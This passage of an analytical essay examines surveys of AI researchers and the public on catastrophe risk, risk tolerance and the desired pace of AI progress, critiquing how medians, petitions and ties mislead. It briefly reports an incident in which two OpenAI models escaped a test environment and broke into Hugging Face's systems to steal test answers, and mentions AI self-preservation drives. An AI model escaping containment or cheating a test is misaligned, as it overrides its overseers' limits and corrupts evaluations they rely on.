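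The letter is also specifically about *automated* AI development, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues expected AI agents to grow gradually from assistants into "autonomous AI developers", though they disagreed about what would happen next. The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues presented the argument that such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41–60%.

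Someone who chose "current speed" or "somewhat faster" in ESPAI could therefore sign the letter without contradiction, since neither answer means wanting progress to become ten times faster. A signature is compatible with nearly every answer to ESPAI's question, so the letter doesn't show how signatories would have answered it.

The signatories' comments confirm that they don't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give "much-needed time to make it go well" and that people must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was more tentative. He signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about a "possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he hoped companies would start designing these without waiting for the government. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories,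 told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Gao could want slower progress without wanting a pause, but he plainly wants more than the option of slowing down later.

We can't tell from the number of signatures how common any of these views is, because we don't know how many people could have signed. The website listed 1,171 signatories at one point in late July, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, the day after publication. The 1,171 signatories would be 23% of 5,000 eligible people, 6% of 20,000, or about 1% of 100,000. It is also unclear who should count as eligible, since Google and Meta employ many thousands of people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and the signatories include employees of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines.

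A reliable headcount would establish only the minimum level of support, because a petition, unlike a survey, doesn't record people who answer no. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the request, but they may also have missed the email, feared for their jobs, disliked involving the US government, or thought the request too weak to bother with. If 23% of eligible staff had signed, support for the request could be anywhere from 23% to nearly 100%, assuming those who signed meant it.

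That assumption isn't entirely reliable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their signatures make it safer for junior employees to sign, and perhaps a little awkward not to, whereas people answering an anonymous survey don't have to consider what their boss will think. The signatories are also "employees", who aren't necessarily researchers. The first 20 names include Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's head of public benefit.

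Timing may also have affected who signed. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that the incident caused widespread alarm inside the companies. Some employees who signed that week might not have signed in the spring, and their support could weaken or strengthen depending on what happens next. A survey repeated every few months would track these changes.

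For some purposes, though, the letter is useful even without a denominator. It shows that some people who build frontier AI want the means to slow it down, including some with real influence over what the companies do. A government judging whether the industry would cooperate with an international effort might reasonably care more about those few influential signatories than about a percentage.

To find out what the rest of the workforce thinks, someone would have to survey a random sample of the companies' research staff in private, with an option to disagree. The companies could do this more easily than any outside group because they have the staff lists. Ideally, an independent organisation would collect the answers so that employees could trust the promise of anonymity. Asking the same people ESPAI's pace question and whether they support the letter's request would also show how many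 of those who want the means to slow AI down want to start using them now.

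## Comparing each person's tolerance with their own risk estimate

Survey results on risk, tolerance and pace may not show whether each researcher's answers are consistent. To find out how many researchers think AI is already too dangerous, organisers have to compare each person's risk estimate with the highest risk that person would accept.

### Why group medians can mislead

Suppose three researchers answer both questions:

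| Researcher | Risk estimate | Highest risk they accept | Is the risk above their limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 2% | No |
| Ben | 5% | 4% | Yes |
| Chloe | 30% | 40% | No |

Only Ben finds the risk too high, but anyone who saw only the medians would conclude that the typical researcher does, because the median estimate is 5% and the median tolerance is 4%. The means would hide Ben's objection, because the mean estimate (12%) is below the mean tolerance (about 15%).

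If the tolerances were swapped so that Anna would accept 40%, Ben 2% and Chloe 4%, the medians and means would stay the same, but two of the three people would now estimate a risk above their own limit.

The safest method is to subtract each person's tolerance from their own risk estimate before averaging. In the original table, the differences are −1, +1 and −10 points, so the median difference is −1 even though the difference between the medians is +1. The same mismatch can occur in large groups. If researchers who expect very powerful AI tend to give higher answers to both questions, comparing medians will reveal little about how many researchers estimate a risk above their own tolerance.

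### The Institute for Security and Technology survey

In September 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published a comparison of each respondent's risk tolerance with that person's own risk estimate. The respondents were US national security professionals, so the results don't show what AI researchers accept.

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, and 93% had some experience with AI policy, risk or strategy. Each could receive $150 for the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes, and 16 answered in an interview. The Future of Life Institute supported the project, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, a partner in the project.

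Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this recruitment method probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. In the foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far either way. A larger sample can't ensure that, because inviting more people from the same networks reduces chance error but not any bias in those networks.

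One question asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Another asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should take for the sake of leading the world in AI. For both, respondents chose from ranges of probability:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 5% or higher | 40% |
| | 10% or higher | 26% |
| Risk tolerance | Below 1% | 35% |
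| | 5% or higher | 26% |
| | 20% or higher | 12% |
| | Too uncertain to say | 24% |

For each question, the higher categories include the ones below them in the table, so the 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more are also part of the 26%. About 15% of respondents have a risk tolerance between 1% and 5%.

These separate distributions don't show how many people were over their own limits. The 26% who would accept a risk of at least 5% might be mostly the same people who expected a risk that high, in which case few of them would object to it. They might also be people who thought the risk was tiny. For the paired comparison, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Their percentages work out to these numbers of people:

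| Risk estimate compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The headline figure of 61% combines the first two rows. People whose risk estimate is clearly above their limit outnumber those whose estimate is clearly below it by only three, so the majority depends on including the nine ties.

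When a person's two answers tie by falling in the same range, we can't tell which was higher. Someone who expects a 4% risk and would accept 2% has both answers between 1% and 5%, and so does someone who expects 2% and would accept 4%. In the lowest range, a person could expect a 0.9% risk and accept only one in a million, which is thousands of times lower, and both answers would still fall below 1%. If at least four of the nine people whose answers tied expect more risk than they would accept, then so does a majority of the 56.

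Whether the headline figure should include ties also depends on the question's exact wording, which the report paraphrases in two ways. In the main text, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the limit as the *maximum* risk that respondents believed society should accept. On that reading, a person whose estimate falls in the same range as their limit could be just inside or just outside it. But in one chart caption, the answers are described as levels of risk at which pursuing AI leadership would be *unacceptable*. If respondents understood the question that way, anyone with a tie considered the risk they expected unacceptable, and 61% would be the right figure to report. Without the original wording, the fairest summary is that 45% of respondents gave a risk estimate above their limit, 16% gave one in the same range and 39% gave one below it.

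That summary covers only half of the sample. If everyone answered the tolerance question, the 24% who were too uncertain to name a limit account for about 27 of the 55 missing people, and the rest lacked a usable risk estimate. The 34 people whose risk estimate is at or above their limit are 31% of all 111 respondents, but the true share could be as high as 80%, depending on the missing people's answers. The missing people may differ from the others, because a person who refuses to name an acceptable number of deaths may object to trading lives for leadership at all.

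If the 56 people had been drawn at random, the 61% result would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Several restatements of the result are less accurate than the original. The heading of one appendix chart says that most experts put the risk above their acceptable threshold, but only 45% did. Elsewhere in the report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe the risk "right now" exceeds their limit, although the question covered the period to 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release gave the 61% without mentioning that it applied only to people who answered both questions. The summary on the institute's website does include this condition.

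At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described the result as being about humans losing control of AI (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the catastrophe question would also count a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help. In the same survey, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats.

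It is hard to draw a policy conclusion from this comparison because the estimate covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, while the limit is the risk worth taking for AI leadership. An official might expect an 8% risk and accept 5%. If she thinks 7 of those 8 percentage points come from hostile states and terrorists whatever the United States does, then giving up American leadership would remove at most one point and might add some. Her estimate exceeds her limit, but she could still sensibly favour staying in the lead. It would be better to ask how much of the risk comes from pursuing leadership, and compare that part with the limit.

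When the survey asked respondents to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. These results are compatible with the finding that 61% put the risk at or above their limit. That 61% is 34 people, and the 32% who lean towards safety are about 35 people if everyone answered the question about speed, so anywhere from none to all of the 34 could lean towards safety. The institute has the individual answers and invites researchers to propose further analyses, so they could easily request a count of the overlap.

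The results may also be out of date. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as pointing out that the survey closed just before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such news could raise people's risk estimates without changing how much risk they would accept, so more people's estimates would exceed their limits. It could also make some respondents more cautious and lower their limits. Asking the same people both questions again would show which of these happened.

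### When slowing down pays

Someone who is over their limit won't necessarily want a slowdown, because that also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. The rule for waiting applies here too, with *B* again the benefit of AI if there is no catastrophe and *L* the loss if there is one. If slowing down cuts the probability of catastrophe from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and costs *C* in delayed benefits, the present pace is worth *B* − *p*₀ × (*B* + *L*) and the slower one *B* − *p*₁ × (*B* + *L*) − *C*. Slowing down is therefore better when:

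(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*B* + *L*) > *C*

The answer should depend on the difference between the two probabilities, not on the size of *p*₀ by itself. A person who expects a 30% risk and a person who expects a 3% risk should therefore give the same answer if both think slowing down would lower the risk by two percentage points and have the same downsides.

A person's risk tolerance can replace the terms that are hard to measure. If *t* is the break-even probability, then *t* = *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*). Let *c* be the share of the benefit lost through delay, so that *c* = *C* ÷ *B*. Dividing both sides of the rule by (*B* + *L*) gives:

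*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *c* × *t*

Someone who would accept a 10% risk, and who thinks a slowdown would waste a tenth of AI's benefits, should want it if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point (0.1 × 10%). With a tolerance of 1%, a cut of a tenth of a point would be enough. The table applies the rule to four researchers who all have a tolerance of 10% and all expect to lose a tenth of the benefits:

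| Researcher | Risk at the present pace | Risk at a slower pace | Reduction | Does slowing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 30% | 29.5% | 0.5 points | No |
| Elsa | 30% | 20% | 10 points | Yes |
| Farid | 3% | 1% | 2 points | Yes |
| Greta | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | No |

Farid's risk estimate is far below the limit he would accept, but he should still want to slow down, because reducing the risk by two percentage points matters more to him than avoiding a small delay. Dev shouldn't want to slow down even though his estimate is three times his limit, because he thinks slowing down would hardly reduce the risk.

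Dev's position makes more sense once we include the option of stopping for good. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, the present pace is worth −2 to him, the slower pace −2.05 and stopping 0, so he would much rather stop than continue at either pace. But ESPAI's pace question didn't include stopping as an option, so a respondent like Dev might well have chosen "current speed", and readers would have thought he was content with the pace when he was one of the most worried people in the survey.

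The rule leaves some things out, and most of them favour slowing down. A delay can't forfeit benefits that a catastrophe would have destroyed anyway, so people who think catastrophe is likely should count fewer benefits as lost. A slowdown also postpones any catastrophe it fails to prevent, and the five extra years of life are a benefit. But slowing down could raise the risk, for example if careful developers obeyed the rules and careless ones didn't. Then *p*₁ would be higher than *p*₀, and there would be no reduction in risk to justify the delay.

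A researcher who worries about mass unemployment may see slower progress as a net benefit because society would have longer to adapt, even if she puts the chance of catastrophe at zero. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 7% of AI researchers named the effect on jobs as their biggest worry, about twice as many as named existential risk, so there could be many people like her among those who want slower progress.

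Good evidence on how much slowing down would help is harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median risk of 10% by 2100 under rapid AI progress and 2% under slow progress. If a slowdown could reduce risk by the full eight points, it would be worthwhile for someone with a tolerance of 10% unless it lost more than 80% of AI's benefits. This probably overstates the case for a slowdown. The experts were imagining a world in which AI improves slowly for whatever reason, perhaps because the remaining problems turned out to be hard, and a policy that held back an otherwise easy technology might not be as safe. The eight points are also a difference between two medians, which may not match the typical expert's own estimate of the difference.

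### Whether high estimates and support for going on conflict

Giving a high probability of catastrophe and still wanting AI development to continue doesn't by itself make a researcher a hypocrite, though people often make that accusation and it is sometimes fair. Chloe expects a 30% risk and would accept 40%, so her answers are consistent, even if many people would find her limit appalling. Dev objects to the risk but thinks the proposed slowdown would barely reduce it. A third researcher might think a slowdown would work if everyone joined, but expect some countries to refuse.

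There is a real conflict when a person's estimate is above their own limit, they believe that a worldwide halt is possible, they were judging the same catastrophe and the same benefits in both answers, and they still prefer to go on. A similar conflict arises if someone opposes a slowdown that, by their own figures, reduces the risk by more than *c* × *t*. To detect either one, a survey has to ask the same person for all of the numbers:

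1. *If AI development continues at its present pace worldwide, what is the probability that it will cause human extinction before 2100?*
2. *What would that probability be if every developer in the world moved at half the present pace for the next ten years?*
3. *If the only alternative were to give up advanced AI for good, what is the highest probability of extinction at which you would still go on?*
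4. *What share of AI's total benefits would the world lose through the slowdown in question 2?*
5. *Which would you prefer: the present pace, the slowdown in question 2, or giving up advanced AI for good?*
6. *Is the probability you gave in question 1 higher than you would accept, about right at your limit, or lower?*

The sixth question is a useful check on the first and third because it repeats information they already contain. It also settles the ties that caused so much trouble in the national security survey, because respondents can say whether their risk estimate is above or below their tolerance.

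Some people's preferences won't match their numbers, but not all of them are irrational. A few will be mismatched only because of small errors, since hardly anyone can tell whether they would accept a 4% or a 6% risk. Others will have reasons that the formula ignores, such as the lack of consent from the people at risk. The fairest test is to show respondents what their own answers imply and ask which one they would like to change. This would distinguish people who lower their risk estimate from people who decide they want a slowdown after all.

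### What ESPAI's individual answers could show

ESPAI had no question about how much risk researchers would accept, so nobody can use it to count those whose risk estimates exceed their own limits. But the 2023 round covered risk and how fast researchers want AI to advance, and the individual answers are public.

The published totals limit how closely the two sets of answers can match. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. On the pace question, 34.7% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in the first group, 23% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction and didn't want AI to slow down. They would be at least 40% of everyone who gave a probability that high. These figures assume that the people who answered the pace question were typical of the sample.

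The totals are also consistent with all of the 58% preferring the current speed or faster, in which case all the support for slower progress would come from people who thought the risk was below 5%. That seems very unlikely, but ruling it out requires a *cross-tabulation*, a table that divides people by their answers to one question and shows how each group answered the other.

Here is how to build one from ESPAI's data:

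1. Keep only the people who answered both the pace question and the general risk question, and report how many there are.
2. Sort them by their risk estimate. Exactly 5% and exactly 10% should have rows of their own, because so many people choose round numbers that moving them between groups could change the result.
3. For each row, give the shares who wanted slower progress, the current speed and faster progress.
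4. Repeat the analysis for each version of the extinction question separately, since the wording changed the answers and pooling them would mix different measurements.
5. Compare people who expect advanced AI at similar dates. Someone who expects it in ten years may give both a higher risk and a different preferred pace for that reason alone.

If the share who want slower progress rises steeply from the top row to the bottom, fear of catastrophe probably explains much of the support for a slowdown. If it barely rises, most of that support must have other causes, or many worried researchers must doubt that slowing down would help. ESPAI's data couldn't distinguish between those last two explanations, because the survey didn't ask how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

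### How researchers' views group together

Two surveys have tried to group AI researchers by their broader outlook, and both help explain why researchers' risk estimates don't always match how fast they want AI to advance.

Field asked 111 AI professionals how much they agreed with nine statements and found that some answers tended to go together. He describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

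These outlooks were related to when people wanted to build AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted to build AGI gave it 1.8. This fits the rule for slowing down, because a slowdown would remove little danger if an off switch will always work.

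Field has stronger evidence that certain beliefs go together than that researchers form two distinct groups. The correlations between answers would look much the same if researchers were spread along a range between the two outlooks, with most near the middle. The outlooks also overlap. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can think that the loudest warnings are exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on the problem.

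Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. He asked respondents about concepts including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had *heard* of it.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Being worried about AI could also lead people to read more about safety.

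Field tested this idea on a small scale by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random and then repeating the nine statements. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly moved, and the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. This gives no support to the hope that researchers would change their minds if someone just showed them the arguments. It doesn't refute the explanation either, because a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment and only 87 people continued past it.

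Field's paper has "P(doom)" in its title but doesn't report respondents' numerical risk estimates, so we can't compare anyone's estimate with their preferred date for AGI. Bao and colleagues' study of 2,352 AI scientists didn't use probabilities of catastrophe either, but it measured expected risks and expected benefits separately, so a person could score high on both.

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) appears to describe the same survey in detail. In March and April 2022, Bao emailed 29,655 scientists at US institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020, and 8% took part. They rated how likely AI was to have each of ten consequences, which included better health, a stronger economy, lost jobs, threats to liberty and too much power in a few hands, but not extinction.

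For the study published in 2025, Bao and colleagues used a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues report these results:

| Group | What its members expect from AI | Share of AI scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits | 40.9% |
| Ambiguous | Middling risks and benefits | 28.8% |
| Positive | High benefits and low risks | 20.6% |
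| Sceptical | High risks and low benefits | 9.5% |
| Indifferent | Low risks and low benefits | 0.2% |

The largest group expects both large risks and large benefits from AI. This pattern could make group medians misleading, because people who see large risks may also accept large risks for the sake of the benefits. A scientist who rates the risks of AI as high is about four times as likely to be ambivalent as sceptical. If the same is true of catastrophic risks, a high risk estimate would be a poor reason to assume that someone wants AI to slow down.

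The exact shares are less reliable than the general pattern. In her dissertation, Bao analysed 2,199 of the respondents with a related method that first reduced each answer to low, medium or high. The ambivalent group again came to 41%, but 21% were sceptical and only 9% were in the ambiguous middle. The share of sceptics among largely the same respondents can therefore be one in ten or one in five, depending on how the analyst draws the boundaries. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so the groups may have changed size a good deal since.

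Bao checked for nonresponse bias by comparing people who answered the first invitation with those who needed reminders. She found no significant differences in age, gender or job title and concluded that there was no obvious self-selection. The check is reasonable, but it can't show much about the 92% who never answered, because everyone in the comparison eventually did.

Half of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that AGI is inevitable. This half was more likely than the rest to name existential risk or alignment as their biggest worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The rule for slowing down offers one explanation for this apparent contradiction. A person who thinks AGI will arrive whatever anyone does may also think that a slowdown wouldn't reduce the danger.

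But the figures don't show that any researcher holds both views. Only 5% of the group named those worries, so the people who want fast progress could be entirely different from the people who fear extinction. As with Anna, Ben and Chloe, we would need each person's answers to both questions to know.

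## Comparing researchers with the public

Separate surveys can't show whether AI researchers are keener than the public to press ahead with AI, because their wording differs. Studies that use the same question for both groups are more useful, and at least one included a question about pace.

### One pace question for experts and voters

In October 2023, the same month as ESPAI, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 118 AI experts and 396 US registered voters what "we" should do about the risks from advanced AI. Respondents could choose to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. (The paper's main text gives the samples as 120 and 400, which includes two experts who didn't finish and four voters who failed the attention checks.)

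Voters were more likely than experts to choose slowing or pausing over maintaining or accelerating. The difference is far too large to be chance (χ² = 56.04, with three degrees of freedom). The paper charts the share who chose each option, and the anonymised answers are public. If the test used the raw counts, its result implies that the share of voters who wanted a slowdown or pause was at most about 39 percentage points higher than the share of experts who did.

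The study is better evidence that the two groups differed than of how many people in either wanted a slowdown. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 1.5% of them completed the survey. The organisers planned to stop once they had enough people, so this isn't a normal response rate, but the sample consisted of the quickest and most interested recipients. The email's subject line was "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", whereas ESPAI's invitation didn't mention risk.

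The organisers also had to weight the voter sample heavily to make it resemble the electorate, which left it only about as precise as a random sample of 141 people. A percentage from either group has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Before answering the question about pace, respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 alarming scenarios, including terrorist attacks and human extinction. That probably made both groups more cautious. It's less likely to have caused the gap between them, because everyone rated the same scenarios, though the list may have shocked voters more than researchers, who were already familiar with such scenarios.

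### The University College London survey

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) is much larger. They collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The final dataset includes responses from 4,260 people.

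O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the people they emailed, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis, so AI Impacts' description of this survey is accurate. O'Donovan and colleagues say they analyzed only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box, which presumably explains why a fifth of the completed surveys were left out of the analysis.

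About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. The sample includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool, so it is broader than ESPAI's sample of conference authors. A quarter of respondents worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China.

O'Donovan and colleagues copied some questions from surveys of the UK public so that they could compare the answers:

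| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on their work | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |
| Don't know (on the permission question) | 5% | 25% |

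The researchers came from 92 countries and the public respondents from only one, but O'Donovan and colleagues checked the UK-based researchers separately and found no substantial differences on the major issues.

On the permission question, 49% of the public and 49% of university researchers wanted explicit permission, counting only people who had an opinion. When everyone is counted, researchers appear more protective of creators by up to ten points, because a quarter of the public had no opinion. Comparing the two groups can therefore mislead even when the question wording matches.

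More than a third of the UK public couldn't see AI improving people's lives, a view that hardly any researchers shared. The two groups agreed much more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both most often picked disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

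The survey asked researchers whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for the public.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who answered, 3.4% (about 126) named existential risk. In ESPAI, the median estimate of the probability of extinction-level outcomes was 5%. The 3.4% doesn't refute that estimate, though people sometimes treat it as if it did, because it is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their top worry, not how likely they think it is.

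Suppose every researcher thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of flooding elections with fake videos. They might all name the fake videos as their biggest worry, because they expect to see them happen. The UCL survey would then find that 0% of researchers worried most about extinction, and ESPAI would find a median extinction risk of 5%.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who read thousands of them as the main coder, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. 4.0% of answers fell into that category, and 1.0% fell into "disempowerment", which ESPAI counts alongside extinction. One answer could go into up to three categories, so the share who named at least one of these worries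 is between 4% and 8.4%.

The two results are still odd together, because anyone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put a 5% chance of extinction above almost everything else on the UCL list. Perhaps researchers, like most people, don't rank their worries that way. Or perhaps many who answer 5% to a survey question about extinction don't believe it the way they believe that AI will put people out of work. The UCL team never asked for a probability, so we can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

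ESPAI's question made people consider extinction, including some who would never have thought of it, while UCL's open question misses anyone who takes extinction seriously but thought of something else first. The UCL result therefore supports the claim that few AI researchers think of extinction first, but not that few think it could happen.

### Benefits divide the groups more than risks do

The study of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues included a comparison with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues report the share of each group with each outlook:

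| What people expect from AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| High risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Middling risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| High benefits and low risks | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| High risks and low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Low risks and low benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Adding up the rows shows that about 50% of the scientists in this study expected high risks, compared with 47% of the public. The scientists were much more likely to expect high benefits, at 62% compared with 26% of the public.

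A Pew Research Center survey conducted in 2024 and published in 2025 found a similar gap. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73% of AI experts thought AI would be good for jobs, compared with 23% of US adults. Both groups wanted more regulation, though, according to O'Donovan and colleagues.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters rated the 18 scenarios as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. Bao's survey may have produced a different result because it left out extinction. Voters may agree with experts about ordinary harms but disagree about extreme ones. Both groups in the 2023 study agreed that existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much worse.

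### Trust and priorities in 2019

Zhang and colleagues compared their 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers with a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. This older comparison is useful mainly for its findings on trust. Both groups rated how much they trusted various institutions to handle AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The questions were similar but not identical.

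Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, giving it an average rating of 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. The public trusted the US military more, rating it 1.56, compared with 0.73 among researchers working in the United States. Both groups trusted Facebook less than any other American technology company.

Researchers and the public also rated how important it was to manage 13 problems over the next ten years. Data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars were in both groups' top five. The largest gap was over the risks of competition between the United States and China, which the public rated 2.52 out of 3 and researchers 1.77. Researchers also gave less weight than the public to making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", although 68% of them wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it had at the time.

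The published comparison does not cover how fast AI should advance or how much risk is acceptable. Respondents to the same 2019 survey seemed optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a second paper from the project. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, so it is better treated as history than as a description of what either group thinks now.

### Current American opinion on pace

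Recent polls show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 points. The full split appears in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found much the same, with one extra option:

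| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | No figure |

The AP-NORC figures add up to 99%, so almost everyone must have given an answer. If opinion was steady between the two polls, the people who would have said "not sure" mostly chose "about right" or "too slow" when they had to choose, and almost none chose "too fast". That would mean the "too fast" majority is fairly firm, while the other two groups include people without much of an opinion. Leaving out the people who were unsure raises Pew's 63% to 75%.

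A CBS News poll published on 18 September found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Respondents were optimistic about scientific advances, but more pessimistic than optimistic about AI overall. They wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, so we shouldn't read the AP-NORC majority as support for a halt.

Opinion also varies widely within the public. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. That 22-point gap is larger than many of the reported differences between experts and the public.

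### Why we can't subtract ESPAI's figures from these

In surveys, 64% of Americans think AI is advancing too fast, while 34.7% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress. The two figures differ in almost every respect, so subtracting one from the other does not show that the public is 29 points more cautious than researchers.

AP-NORC respondents judged AI's present pace, while ESPAI respondents chose which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A nurse might think AI has come into her hospital too fast for proper training, but be most optimistic about a future in which medical AI keeps improving at today's rate. She would count towards AP-NORC's 64% and ESPAI's "current speed" group.

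The AP-NORC question was also about AI in the United States, whereas Grace and colleagues asked about the whole world and specified that no country would fall behind another. Some Americans may have called the current pace "about right" only because they fear losing to China.

The dates matter even more, because ESPAI's answers are from October 2023 and AI has sped up since. An acceleration of one step on ESPAI's scale would raise the share of researchers who want slower progress to 61.6%, leaving a gap with the public of about two points. We don't know whether this happened, so the gap could be 29 points or about two, which is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Replacing ESPAI with the survey reported in November 2026, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, would give a gap of less than 14 points but introduce new differences in wording.

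### What polls reveal about the public's risk tolerance

The public polls described here measured support for conditions on AI development, rather than the probability of catastrophe people would accept. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Of these, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. Agreement was almost identical in the two parties, at 84% and 83%.

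The same survey suggests that most voters don't want a halt. Another question asked them to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proves them safe. Only 21% chose the ban. So at least 61% of voters both agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI without showing they can control it and didn't choose the ban. Many of them probably see showing control as one of the safety standards.

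Support for the ban also depended heavily on the alternative. When the other option was no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban, three times as many as before. Neither figure measures how likely a catastrophe would have to be before voters wanted to stop.

A poll from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a similar problem. Nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. At least a third of the sample must have supported both, even though a pause would stop development rather than slow it. These respondents may have been agreeing with anything that sounded careful.

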